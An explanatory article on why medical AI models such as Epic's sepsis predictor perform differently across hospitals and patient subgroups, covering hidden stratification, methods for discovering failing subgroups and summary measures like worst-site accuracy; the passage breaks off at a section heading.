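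Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and estimated a mean AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range a hospital should expect, and five of the eleven results lie outside it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other published tests of the model ranged even more widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

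Some of Epic's other tools also vary in accuracy between hospitals. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85 at seven hospitals in one study that Patel and colleagues include. Its readmission model varied less in another study, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.76 at three hospitals.

### Did the newer sepsis model close the gap?

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of algorithm that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

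| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

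The new version beat the old one at all four systems and narrowed the gap between them. The old version's AUROC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A better model therefore does not always leave some sites further behind. But each system had tuned the model, so local data may have contributed as much to the improvement as a better algorithm did.

The thresholds vary more between hospitals than the model's ability to rank patients by risk. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, while Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more patients without any change to the model. Tuning evidently didn't make a given score mean the same thing at both hospitals.

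MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but only 20% of its alarms were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and MetroHealth's specificity had stayed the same, about 50% of its alarms would have been correct.

The bottom row of the table matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises against using scores from that hour for patients who don't yet have one. If we count these patients as missed, the share of sepsis cases caught drops from 60% at every hospital to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. So some of the difference between hospitals comes from how quickly they run blood tests, which AUROC on the remaining patients doesn't reflect.

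### Deployed models on familiar and unfamiliar patients

The sepsis and pneumonia studies cover a few models in one country. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of models that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use. The studies included 209,772 patients, and many compared the model with clinicians on the same cases.

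On patients from the country or city where each model was developed, the models averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for clinicians. On patients from elsewhere, the models averaged 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.45). The clinicians' average was only one point lower on patients from elsewhere, while the models' was 8.8 points lower, so the models seem to have lost their advantage because their own accuracy fell.

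The two groups contain different studies, though, so this comparison doesn't show how the same model performs at the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere. The diseases and the difficulty of the cases may also differ. Clinicians averaged 77.8% over all the comparisons, which is higher than their average in either group, so some comparisons must belong to neither group.

Chen and colleagues read too much into a lack of significance when they describe the loss of advantage as a "performance parity paradox", in which the models still match clinicians where they no longer beat them. In lower-middle-income countries, the models averaged 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, a difference that was also not significant (P = 0.48). A gap of 5.5 points would matter to patients if it were real, and the analysis could easily have missed it because fewer than one in twenty of the patient groups came from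 these countries.

The studies date from 2000 to January 2024, when the literature search ended, so the averages mix old and new systems and include few based on large language models. The researchers also excluded 339 of 510 otherwise eligible studies because they lacked data on patients or performance. The remaining studies may come from unusually careful teams.

### Why hospitals get different results

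Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference affects a model's accuracy. The experiment with invented pneumonia rates isolates the effect of cues that identify the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of labelling practice equally well.

The second Epic model, trained on local records, made predictions for 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. The AUROC of those predictions varied across three official definitions of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. Changing only the definition shifted the AUROC by as much as 0.09, which is almost as large as the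 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

The definition of sepsis also changes the gap between hospitals. Under the quality-reporting definition, the AUROC was 0.93 at the academic hospitals and 0.94 at the community hospitals. Under the surveillance definition, it was 0.82 at the academic hospitals and 0.87 at the community hospitals. Anyone comparing hospitals that label sepsis differently could find a gap where there is none, or miss a real one. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the researchers attributes the disagreement with Epic's own figures to this kind of difference. He argues that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise.

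Even hospitals that share a definition can apply it differently. The four systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis don't appear as missed cases. In the pneumonia study, X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This standard was looser than at the other two sources, and it accounts for some of Mount Sinai's 34.2%.

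The mix of patients a hospital sees, or its case mix, may explain much of the variation in AUROC for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters under the research definition, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below septic ones, so a hospital with many of them can have a high AUROC even if the model ranks the patients on its wards poorly.

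This probably accounts for part of the gap between the four systems. The median stay was about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, and about a day at Michigan and in Oregon. Sepsis also started in the emergency department more often at Emory (71.5% of cases) and MetroHealth (60.3%) than in Oregon (44.2%) or at Michigan (38.9%). Wong and colleagues think that the model detects sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. Comparing AUROC only among admitted patients would show how much of the gap remains.

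Clinical signs can become less informative in sicker patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, at a single hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Machine-learning models maintained their performance across departments better than scores based on fixed rules.

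Prevalence by itself changes accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct, but not AUROC. If a hospital had more septic patients and they were no different from those elsewhere, the model would rank them just as well. So high sepsis rates alone can't explain the low AUROCs at hospitals A and B. The cause must be something that accompanies a high rate, such as sicker patients or a broader definition of sepsis.

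Tissue images can differ between hospitals even when the patients are alike. Pathologists stain tissue with dyes before they examine it, and the colour in the image depends on the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. The image patches from the test hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset look unusual, so accuracy may vary more there than at a typical hospital. Adjusting the colours might reduce this problem, but it can't correct for a different mix of patients.

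Differences in equipment become misleading cues when they coincide with differences in disease rates in the training data, which can happen even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained only at Mount Sinai could gain accuracy there by recognising the machine. The researchers noticed the reversed images only by looking through them by hand.

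## Which patients are missed inside a disease class that looks well recognised?

A model can find most patients with a disease and still miss half of those with one form of it. Comparing hospitals may not reveal this, because the missed form often has no label of its own and may be equally common everywhere.

Suppose 800 patients have an easily recognised form of a disease and 200 have a dangerous form. A model finds 95% of the first group and 50% of the second, which is 760 + 100 = 860 of the 1,000 patients, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. Patients with the dangerous form are a fifth of the total but account for 100 of the 140 missed cases. If ten hospitals each see the two forms in these proportions, a table of sensitivity by hospital has 86% in every row. A newer model that finds 99% of the easily recognised cases and 40% of the dangerous ones would look like an improvement, because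 its overall sensitivity is 87.2%.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses on which the model performs very differently. Medical labels are often coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours in different parts of the lung. Epidemiologists call a related problem a spectrum effect, in which a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the kinds of patients who take it.

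### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The paper's most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist on the team reviewed its errors, found that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

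About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients who had already received treatment. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The three AUROCs are slightly inconsistent. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had compared both groups with the same X-rays of people without pneumothorax, an 80:20 mix would give an overall AUROC of 0.91, not the reported 0.87. The comparison images may have differed between the groups, which would make the exact size of the gap uncertain.

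### Four conditions for the problem

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected a model to do badly on a subclass that is rare, is often mislabelled, has subtle visible signs, or lacks a spurious cue, such as a chest drain, that helps with other cases. They looked for the first three problems in two more sets of X-rays.

| Task and measure | All cases | A well-recognised subclass | A poorly recognised subclass |
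|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (AUROC) | 0.87 | With a drain: 0.94 | Without a drain: 0.77 |
| Abnormal bones and joints (AUROC) | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Hip fracture (sensitivity) | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |

The hip model's overall AUROC was nearly perfect, at 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures. Cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone) made up only 13% of all the fractures but about seven of those missed.

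A model can do poorly even on a common subclass. Degenerative joint disease was present in 43% of the abnormal bone and joint X-rays and metal implants in 11%, yet the model recognised the joint disease far less well than the implants. The disease's signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this failure matters little to patients, because the disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

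To test rarity and wrong labels separately, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday pictures in 20 classes with five subclasses each, using only the 20 class labels. When they removed three quarters of the mountain pictures from training, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, while accuracy on the whole class of outdoor scenes fell only from 87% to 82%. When they instead gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong class label, accuracy fell to 73% on mountains and again to 82% on the whole class. They ran no controlled test for subtle signs or spurious cues, so the evidence for those two conditions comes from medical datasets where several things differ at once.

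### Labelling, auditing and clustering

Specialists can list the important subclasses in advance and label the test cases accordingly, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. This directly measures performance on each listed subclass, but it takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a subclass that nobody thought of. New treatments can also make a list out of date. Researchers also don't always use the labels they have. One well-known skin cancer study had labels for more than 2,000 diagnoses but reported results only for broad categories.

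Error auditing, the method that revealed the chest-drain problem, takes less work. An expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns and labels only the groups that look suspicious. The result depends on what the expert happens to notice, so rare subclasses are easy to overlook. If five of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example had a third form of the disease and the model missed all of them, they would account for only five of the roughly 140 mistakes the expert reviews.

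In clustering, an algorithm first groups the images, and an expert must then inspect the groups and work out what the images in each have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups around central points, on the network's internal representation of each image. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On the bone and joint X-rays, k-means failed to separate the subclasses. Metal implants, for instance, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

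### GEORGE

Later algorithms refined the clustering. Unlike OODSelect, which compares hundreds of models, they examine a single model. GEORGE, from Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, has these steps:

1. Train a network on the broad class labels.
2. Take the values from its second-to-last layer for each image and compress them into fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the images of each class separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically and looking for small clusters that standard methods miss.
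4. Train a new network with GroupDRO, treating the clusters as the groups whose worst result should improve.

If two subclasses look identical in the network's features, the network can't be more accurate on one than on the other. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ somewhat, though not necessarily enough to form a clean cluster.

The clusters can be messy, as they were on the face dataset CelebA. A standard network that sorted faces into "blond" and "not blond" was 95.7% accurate overall but only 40.3% accurate on blond men. In every trial, GEORGE produced a cluster containing at least 88% of the blond men in the training data, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. Accuracy in the worst cluster was 56.7%, so the clusters revealed a serious failure but understated it. Sohoni and colleagues raised accuracy on blond men to 53.7% by retraining with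 the clusters, and to 89.3% by retraining with the true subclass labels.

On skin lesions, GEORGE was more useful for finding a weakness than for fixing it. The standard network had an AUROC of 0.957. Nearly half of the benign images contained a coloured patch that made them easy to classify, and without those images the AUROC was 0.922. On lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, it was 0.875. GEORGE separated a cluster of mostly biopsied lesions in 70% of trials, even though the dataset's creators had not defined them as a subclass. Retraining left the AUROC for these lesions almost unchanged at 0.876.

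Training with the true subclass labels didn't help there either. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a model classifies poorly because they are rare from those that closely resemble another class. Giving a subclass more weight in training can correct for rarity, but it doesn't change how similar two kinds of lesion look.

### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed *Domino* to find failing groups and describe them in words. The algorithm first represents each image as a list of numbers, $z$, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each one. Finally, it finds the phrases closest to each group.

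The mixture model takes account of the classifier's output as well as the look of the image. Leaving out the true labels, which the original Domino also uses, the quantity it maximises is

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is a group, $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's prediction for image $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the predictions count. With $\gamma=0$, the groups depend only on appearance. The true labels let the original version separate images that look alike but that the classifier gets right in one case and wrong in the other.

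The search needs images that the classifier hasn't trained on, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how well Domino finds groups on which a model does badly, using 1,235 settings that each had a known failing group. The groups were rare, had noisy labels or lacked a correlation that helped the model elsewhere, and the data included faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the group exactly in 35% of settings. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the groups, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no failing group.

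### How methods perform in 2025 and 2026

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, reran several algorithms on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. For each failing group, they took the best match among the groups an algorithm discovered and checked the ten images that most clearly belonged to that match. The table gives the average share of those ten images that came from the failing group, for ordinary networks.

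| | Birds on land or water | Faces | Cats and dogs | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino (2022) | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE (2020) | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 (2025) | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Spotlight (2022) | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| k-means | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

Domino still does best on three of the four. But looking only at a group's ten clearest members can make the results look better than they are. Among the bird images, only 5% of all the images in Domino's matched groups came from the failing groups.

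Konforti and colleagues report 78% to 100% for their method, CB-SLICE. It works only with a model that first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them. The concepts in these tests included the backgrounds and other attributes behind the known failures. CB-SLICE could have found the chest-drain problem only if someone had put "chest drain" on the list of concepts, which comes close to labelling the subclasses in advance.

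None of those four datasets is medical. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried a simplified version of Domino on medical images. This version doesn't use the true labels, so a hospital could group new patients before confirming their diagnoses. To test it, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, both more often to those with the disease. The algorithm had no information about these marks, but the groups it formed reflected the combinations of marks and the model's accuracy on each. Such marks are probably much easier to separate than a subtle form of a disease.

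On real skin lesions, the same method found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Just 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, later trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,228 images. On the test images its accuracy was 87%, but its sensitivity was only 47%. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, race and X-ray view, and from 10% to 98% across 15 discovered groups.

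Part of that wider range comes from the method, which sorts images partly by the network's own predictions. A group containing only images the network classified as positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, whatever the patients were like. The group with 98% sensitivity comes close, with a specificity of 2%. Bissoto and colleagues report a significant difference in AUROC only for this group, although the AUROC was below average in several others.

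In a more informative group, which had unusually many heavy men, the network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Sensitivity was 48% for men as a whole and 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40, so the usual breakdowns by sex and by body mass index don't reveal the problem. But the 10% figure has a margin of error of 10 points either way, which suggests it is based on only a few dozen enlarged hearts.

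The groups also depend on the model that represents the images. When a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images replaced the original, no group stood out for body weight, but a group of older patients appeared, with a sensitivity of 17%. A group with many pacemakers appeared with both models, which makes it more credible. Retraining with extra weight on that group raised the mean of sensitivity and specificity for pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this gain could be due to chance.

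### Are the discovered groups real?

A discovered group is useful only if someone can say what its members have in common and the model does badly on new cases that fit the description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested both requirements in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs chosen by Domino, by another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and at random from the model's errors, and wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model failed. The researchers then found up to 40 photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. PlaneSpot shares an author with the study, so the test is independent only for Domino.

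Descriptions based on either algorithm's groups were more often correct than those based on random errors. But a description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer, and people often described the same group differently.

A description can fit every picture in a group and still be wrong about the cause, because these groups consist largely of errors. Ten missed stop signs might all stand in snow, for example, even though the model recognised another 990 stop signs in snow and so was 99% accurate there. The chest-drain finding is convincing because the radiologist labelled both the network's errors and the cases it got right.

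The same caution applies to automated searches of written questions. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, lists combinations of question features with error rates as high as 95%, but presents them as candidates rather than confirmed findings. We also can't tell how many separate problems a model has from the number of failing groups. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing one failing group also improved accuracy on others that overlapped with it.

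### Equal hospitals with different missed patients

Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients as the one in the opening example and the same sensitivity of 86%, but the model there finds 85% of the easy cases and 90% of the dangerous ones. For every 1,000 patients with the disease, the model misses 40 easy cases and 100 dangerous ones at the first hospital, and 120 easy cases and 20 dangerous ones at the second. A table of sensitivity by hospital would list both at 86%, so they would look equally safe.

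A different mix of patients alone can also create a gap between hospitals, as a different mix of species can between wildlife cameras. At a third hospital, where half the patients have the dangerous form, sensitivity would be 72.5% even if the model recognised each form as well as it did at the first. That is 13.5 points lower than at the first hospital, and someone who saw only the gap might wrongly attribute it to the scanner.

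Differences in how many patients have chest drains could easily produce such a gap. At a threshold with 50% specificity, the pneumothorax network found 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without. Its sensitivity would therefore be about 96% on a surgical ward where 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, but about 88% in an emergency department where 20% do.

Comparing sensitivity within each form of the disease would show whether a gap in sensitivity between hospitals comes from the mix of patients or from the hospital. This requires subclass labels only for the patients who have the disease, usually a small share of the total. In the example, the comparison would show that a new scanner at the third hospital is unlikely to help, because the model misses half of the dangerous cases at the first hospital too.

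## Which summary numbers should stand beside pooled accuracy?

Breaking results down by camera, hospital or form of disease can produce hundreds of figures, but people choosing a model usually want one or two. Other summary numbers also omit information, as pooled accuracy does, and the best model by one measure may not be the best by another.

### Six ways to summarise the same results

Pooled accuracy is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen case right. It suits someone who handles all the cases in the same proportions as the pooled data, such as a company that processes every hospital's scans centrally and pays for each error.

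Site-averaged accuracy is the expected accuracy at a site chosen at random. If there are $S$ sites and the model's accuracy at site $s$ is $a_s$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s a_s .$$

An ecologist about to install another camera should look at this figure, if the tested cameras resemble the new one. Worst-site accuracy, $\min_s a_s$, matters most to the people at that site and to a regulator who wants to guarantee everyone a minimum accuracy.

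When there are many sites, a low percentile is steadier than the minimum. For a share $q$ of sites, it is

$$Q_q=\min\Big\{t:\ \frac{\text{number of sites with } a_s\le t}{S}\ \ge q\Big\}.$$

At least nine in ten sites reach the 10th percentile of site accuracy, so a supplier with thousands of customers can use that figure to state the minimum accuracy nearly all of them will get. The figure stays the same however badly the remaining sites do.

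The other two measures take a share of the cases instead of a share of the sites. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the loss, it equals

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F^{-1}(1-t)\,dt .$$

This measure is useful for a graded loss such as cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct answer. It adds nothing to pooled accuracy if we only count answers as right or wrong, because the worst cases are then the errors. A model with error rate $e$ has an accuracy of $1-e/\alpha$ on the worst share $\alpha$, or zero if $e$ is larger than $\alpha$, so a model with higher pooled accuracy can never do worse.

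Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this problem by averaging the loss within groups of similar cases first. They choose some attributes $Z$, such as site, year or age, and write $\mu(Z)$ for the model's average loss on cases with those attributes. A subpopulation is any mix of these groups that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. In symbols, it is a distribution $Q$ for which the full distribution is $P=aQ+(1-a)Q'$ with $a\ge\alpha$, where $Q'$ describes everyone else. The measure is the highest average loss over all such subpopulations:

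$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(Z)]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the conditional value at risk of $\mu(Z)$. There is therefore no need to search through infinitely many subpopulations. We can sort the groups by loss and average over the worst ones until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the data. This suits a buyer who can't predict which patients or places will become more common, but can say how small a group would still matter.

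The buyer can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ for which $W_\alpha$ stays within it. Li and colleagues call this value, $\alpha^*$, a certificate of robustness. The model performs acceptably on every subpopulation larger than $\alpha^*$, so a smaller $\alpha^*$ is better.

If $Z$ is just the site, $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss at each site. If $Z$ includes age or exact location, hardly any two cases share the same values, so we usually have only one loss for each combination of values. In that case, Li and colleagues train a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from $Z$, then average its highest predictions on another part. To correct for the model's errors, they add the mean difference between actual and predicted loss among the cases with those highest predictions.

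### Two models at five sites

In this invented example, model A is better at the two largest sites and model B at the two smallest.

| Site | Cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 400 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 100 | 40% | 65% |

The measures disagree about which model is better.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
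| Pooled accuracy | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| Site-averaged accuracy | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| Median site | 80% | 80% |
| 25th percentile over sites | 60% | 72% |
| Worst-site accuracy | 40% | 65% |
| Worst subpopulation with at least 10% of cases | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Worst subpopulation with at least 50% of cases | 80.6% | 81.5% |

For the 10% subpopulation, we take the 1,000 cases from the least accurate sites: all 100 from site 5, all 400 from site 4 and 500 from site 3. Model A gets 40 + 240 + 400 = 680 of them right, so its worst-case error is 32%. With $\eta$ equal to site 3's error rate of 20%, the formula also gives 0.2 + 10 × (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.2) = 32%.

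Model B stays ahead on this measure until $\alpha$ reaches about 61%. If the buyer requires at least 75% accuracy, the certificate $\alpha^*$ is 22% for A and 9.4% for B. But on the worst 20% of individual cases, not grouped by site, A leads by 26.5% to 18.7% because its pooled accuracy is higher.

Switching from A to B would lose 230 correct answers at the two largest sites and gain 73 at the two smallest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are at each site, which none of these measures includes. If sites can use different models, this trade is unnecessary. Using A at sites 1 and 2 and B at sites 4 and 5 gives a pooled accuracy of 86.0%, higher than either model alone. We can see this option only in the site-by-site figures.

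### Why the WILDS datasets have different scores

Koh and colleagues chose the main score for each WILDS dataset to suit the way people would use the model.

| Dataset | Main score | Reason | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (land use from satellite images) | Worst-region accuracy | Regions with little data should get good results too | The other four regions, and differences between countries |
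| Amazon (star ratings from review text) | 10th percentile of accuracy over reviewers | Performance should be consistent across users | How badly the model does on the bottom tenth |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Lowest accuracy over eight identities, with toxic and non-toxic comments counted separately | Mentioning an identity shouldn't make a comment look toxic | Comments that mention several identities |
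| iWildCam (species in camera-trap photographs) | Macro F1 | Rare species matter most to ecologists | Differences between cameras |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads in field photographs) | Mean accuracy over imaging sessions | Some sessions have many more images than others | The weakest sessions |
| PovertyMap (household wealth from satellite images) | The lower of the urban and rural correlations with surveyed wealth | Much of the overall correlation comes from telling towns from countryside | Differences between countries |

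On PovertyMap, the correlation is 0.78 overall, but only 0.59 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones. The overall figure is higher than both because it also reflects how well the model separates urban from rural areas, which is easier. Pooling the two hospitals inflated the pneumonia model's AUROC in the same way.

The Amazon test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers, so pooled and reviewer-averaged accuracy are the same, at 71.9%. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8%. If the model were equally accurate on everyone's reviews, chance would still produce some spread, but the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. The 10th percentile is rather coarse for comparing methods. Each review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, and two of the three alternative training methods that Koh and colleagues tried scored within a point of ordinary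 training.

The CivilComments score gives equal weight to two kinds of error, flagging a harmless comment and missing a toxic one. Flagging a harmless comment may matter much more on a website that hides flagged comments automatically than on one that sends them to a moderator.

### Does the choice of measure change which model wins?

On CivilComments, the choice of summary number clearly changes which training method looks better. Ordinary training had 92.2% accuracy overall and 56.0% on the worst group, while GroupDRO had 89.9% and 70.0%. On iWildCam, GroupDRO had slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training (72.7% against 71.6%, well within the variation between runs) but much lower macro F1 (23.9 against 31.0). On FMoW and Amazon, ordinary training had the best average among the methods tested and also the best score in the worst region (FMoW) or at the 10th percentile (Amazon).

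In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison, training over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on a test set rebalanced to give every group equal weight. But models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class, where precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "accuracy on the inverse line", although they compare two scores on the same test data rather than ID and OOD accuracy.

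Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 60 of them and raises 18 false alarms, so its accuracy is 60% on the ill and 98% on the healthy, and 77% of its alarms are correct. A second model detects 85 of the ill patients but also flags 135 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 85% on both groups, and 39% of its alarms are correct. A hospital that judged the models only by worst-group accuracy would choose the second, even though most of its alarms are false.

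The choice of measure also affects when to stop training. Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy, on average, 15.0 points below the best they could have obtained. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no information about groups, reduced this shortfall to 1.8 points. With overall accuracy, the shortfall ranged from 1.9 points on pictures of cats and dogs to 30.9 on a set of chest X-rays. It exceeded 13 points on the four datasets that the paper lists as having imbalanced classes and was at most 5.1 on the other two. Class imbalance therefore probably explains much of the average shortfall, and overall accuracy may be a safer guide when the classes are of similar size.

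Li and colleagues tested whether they could use their measure to pick a better model for FMoW without seeing the later images. They compared four networks with 59% to 61% accuracy on images from the training years. A network trained with a penalty on features that work differently across sources had the best average cross-entropy loss. A version of CLIP did best on the worst-case measure, with groups defined by region, year and other recorded details. On the later images, CLIP was the most accurate of the four overall (56%, against 51% to 53%) and in Africa (38%, against 31% to 33%).

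The network with the best average loss on the older images came close to CLIP in average loss on the later ones (2.94 against 2.84) but had a much higher loss in Africa (4.46 against 3.08). Choosing by average loss would therefore have done most of its harm in Africa. But this is only one comparison of four networks, and CLIP was pretrained on far more varied images. The worst-region score on the older images might not have pointed to a problem in Africa, since the benchmark's baseline was more accurate there than average before 2013.

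In their other experiment, Li and colleagues compared four kinds of model for predicting the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, in 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, both on average and on the worst 5% of patients. But the loss on that 5% was up to six times the average, so the worst-case figure revealed a serious weakness that all four models shared.

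Rankings change more in the 2026 comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Their method, LADDER, came first of eleven on iWildCam by both pooled and site-averaged accuracy, but sixth by macro F1. ARM-CML, which had the best macro F1, came fifth by pooled accuracy and second by site-averaged accuracy. On FMoW, ordinary training tied for eighth of ten by pooled accuracy and came third in the worst region, but the worst-region scores are too close together for that change to mean much.

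Changing the performance measure doesn't necessarily change which training method comes out best. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested methods designed to improve predictions for the patient groups where models perform worst. None consistently beat ordinary training on all the data, whether the researchers measured overall, worst-case or group-by-group performance.

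### Objections to site-level scores

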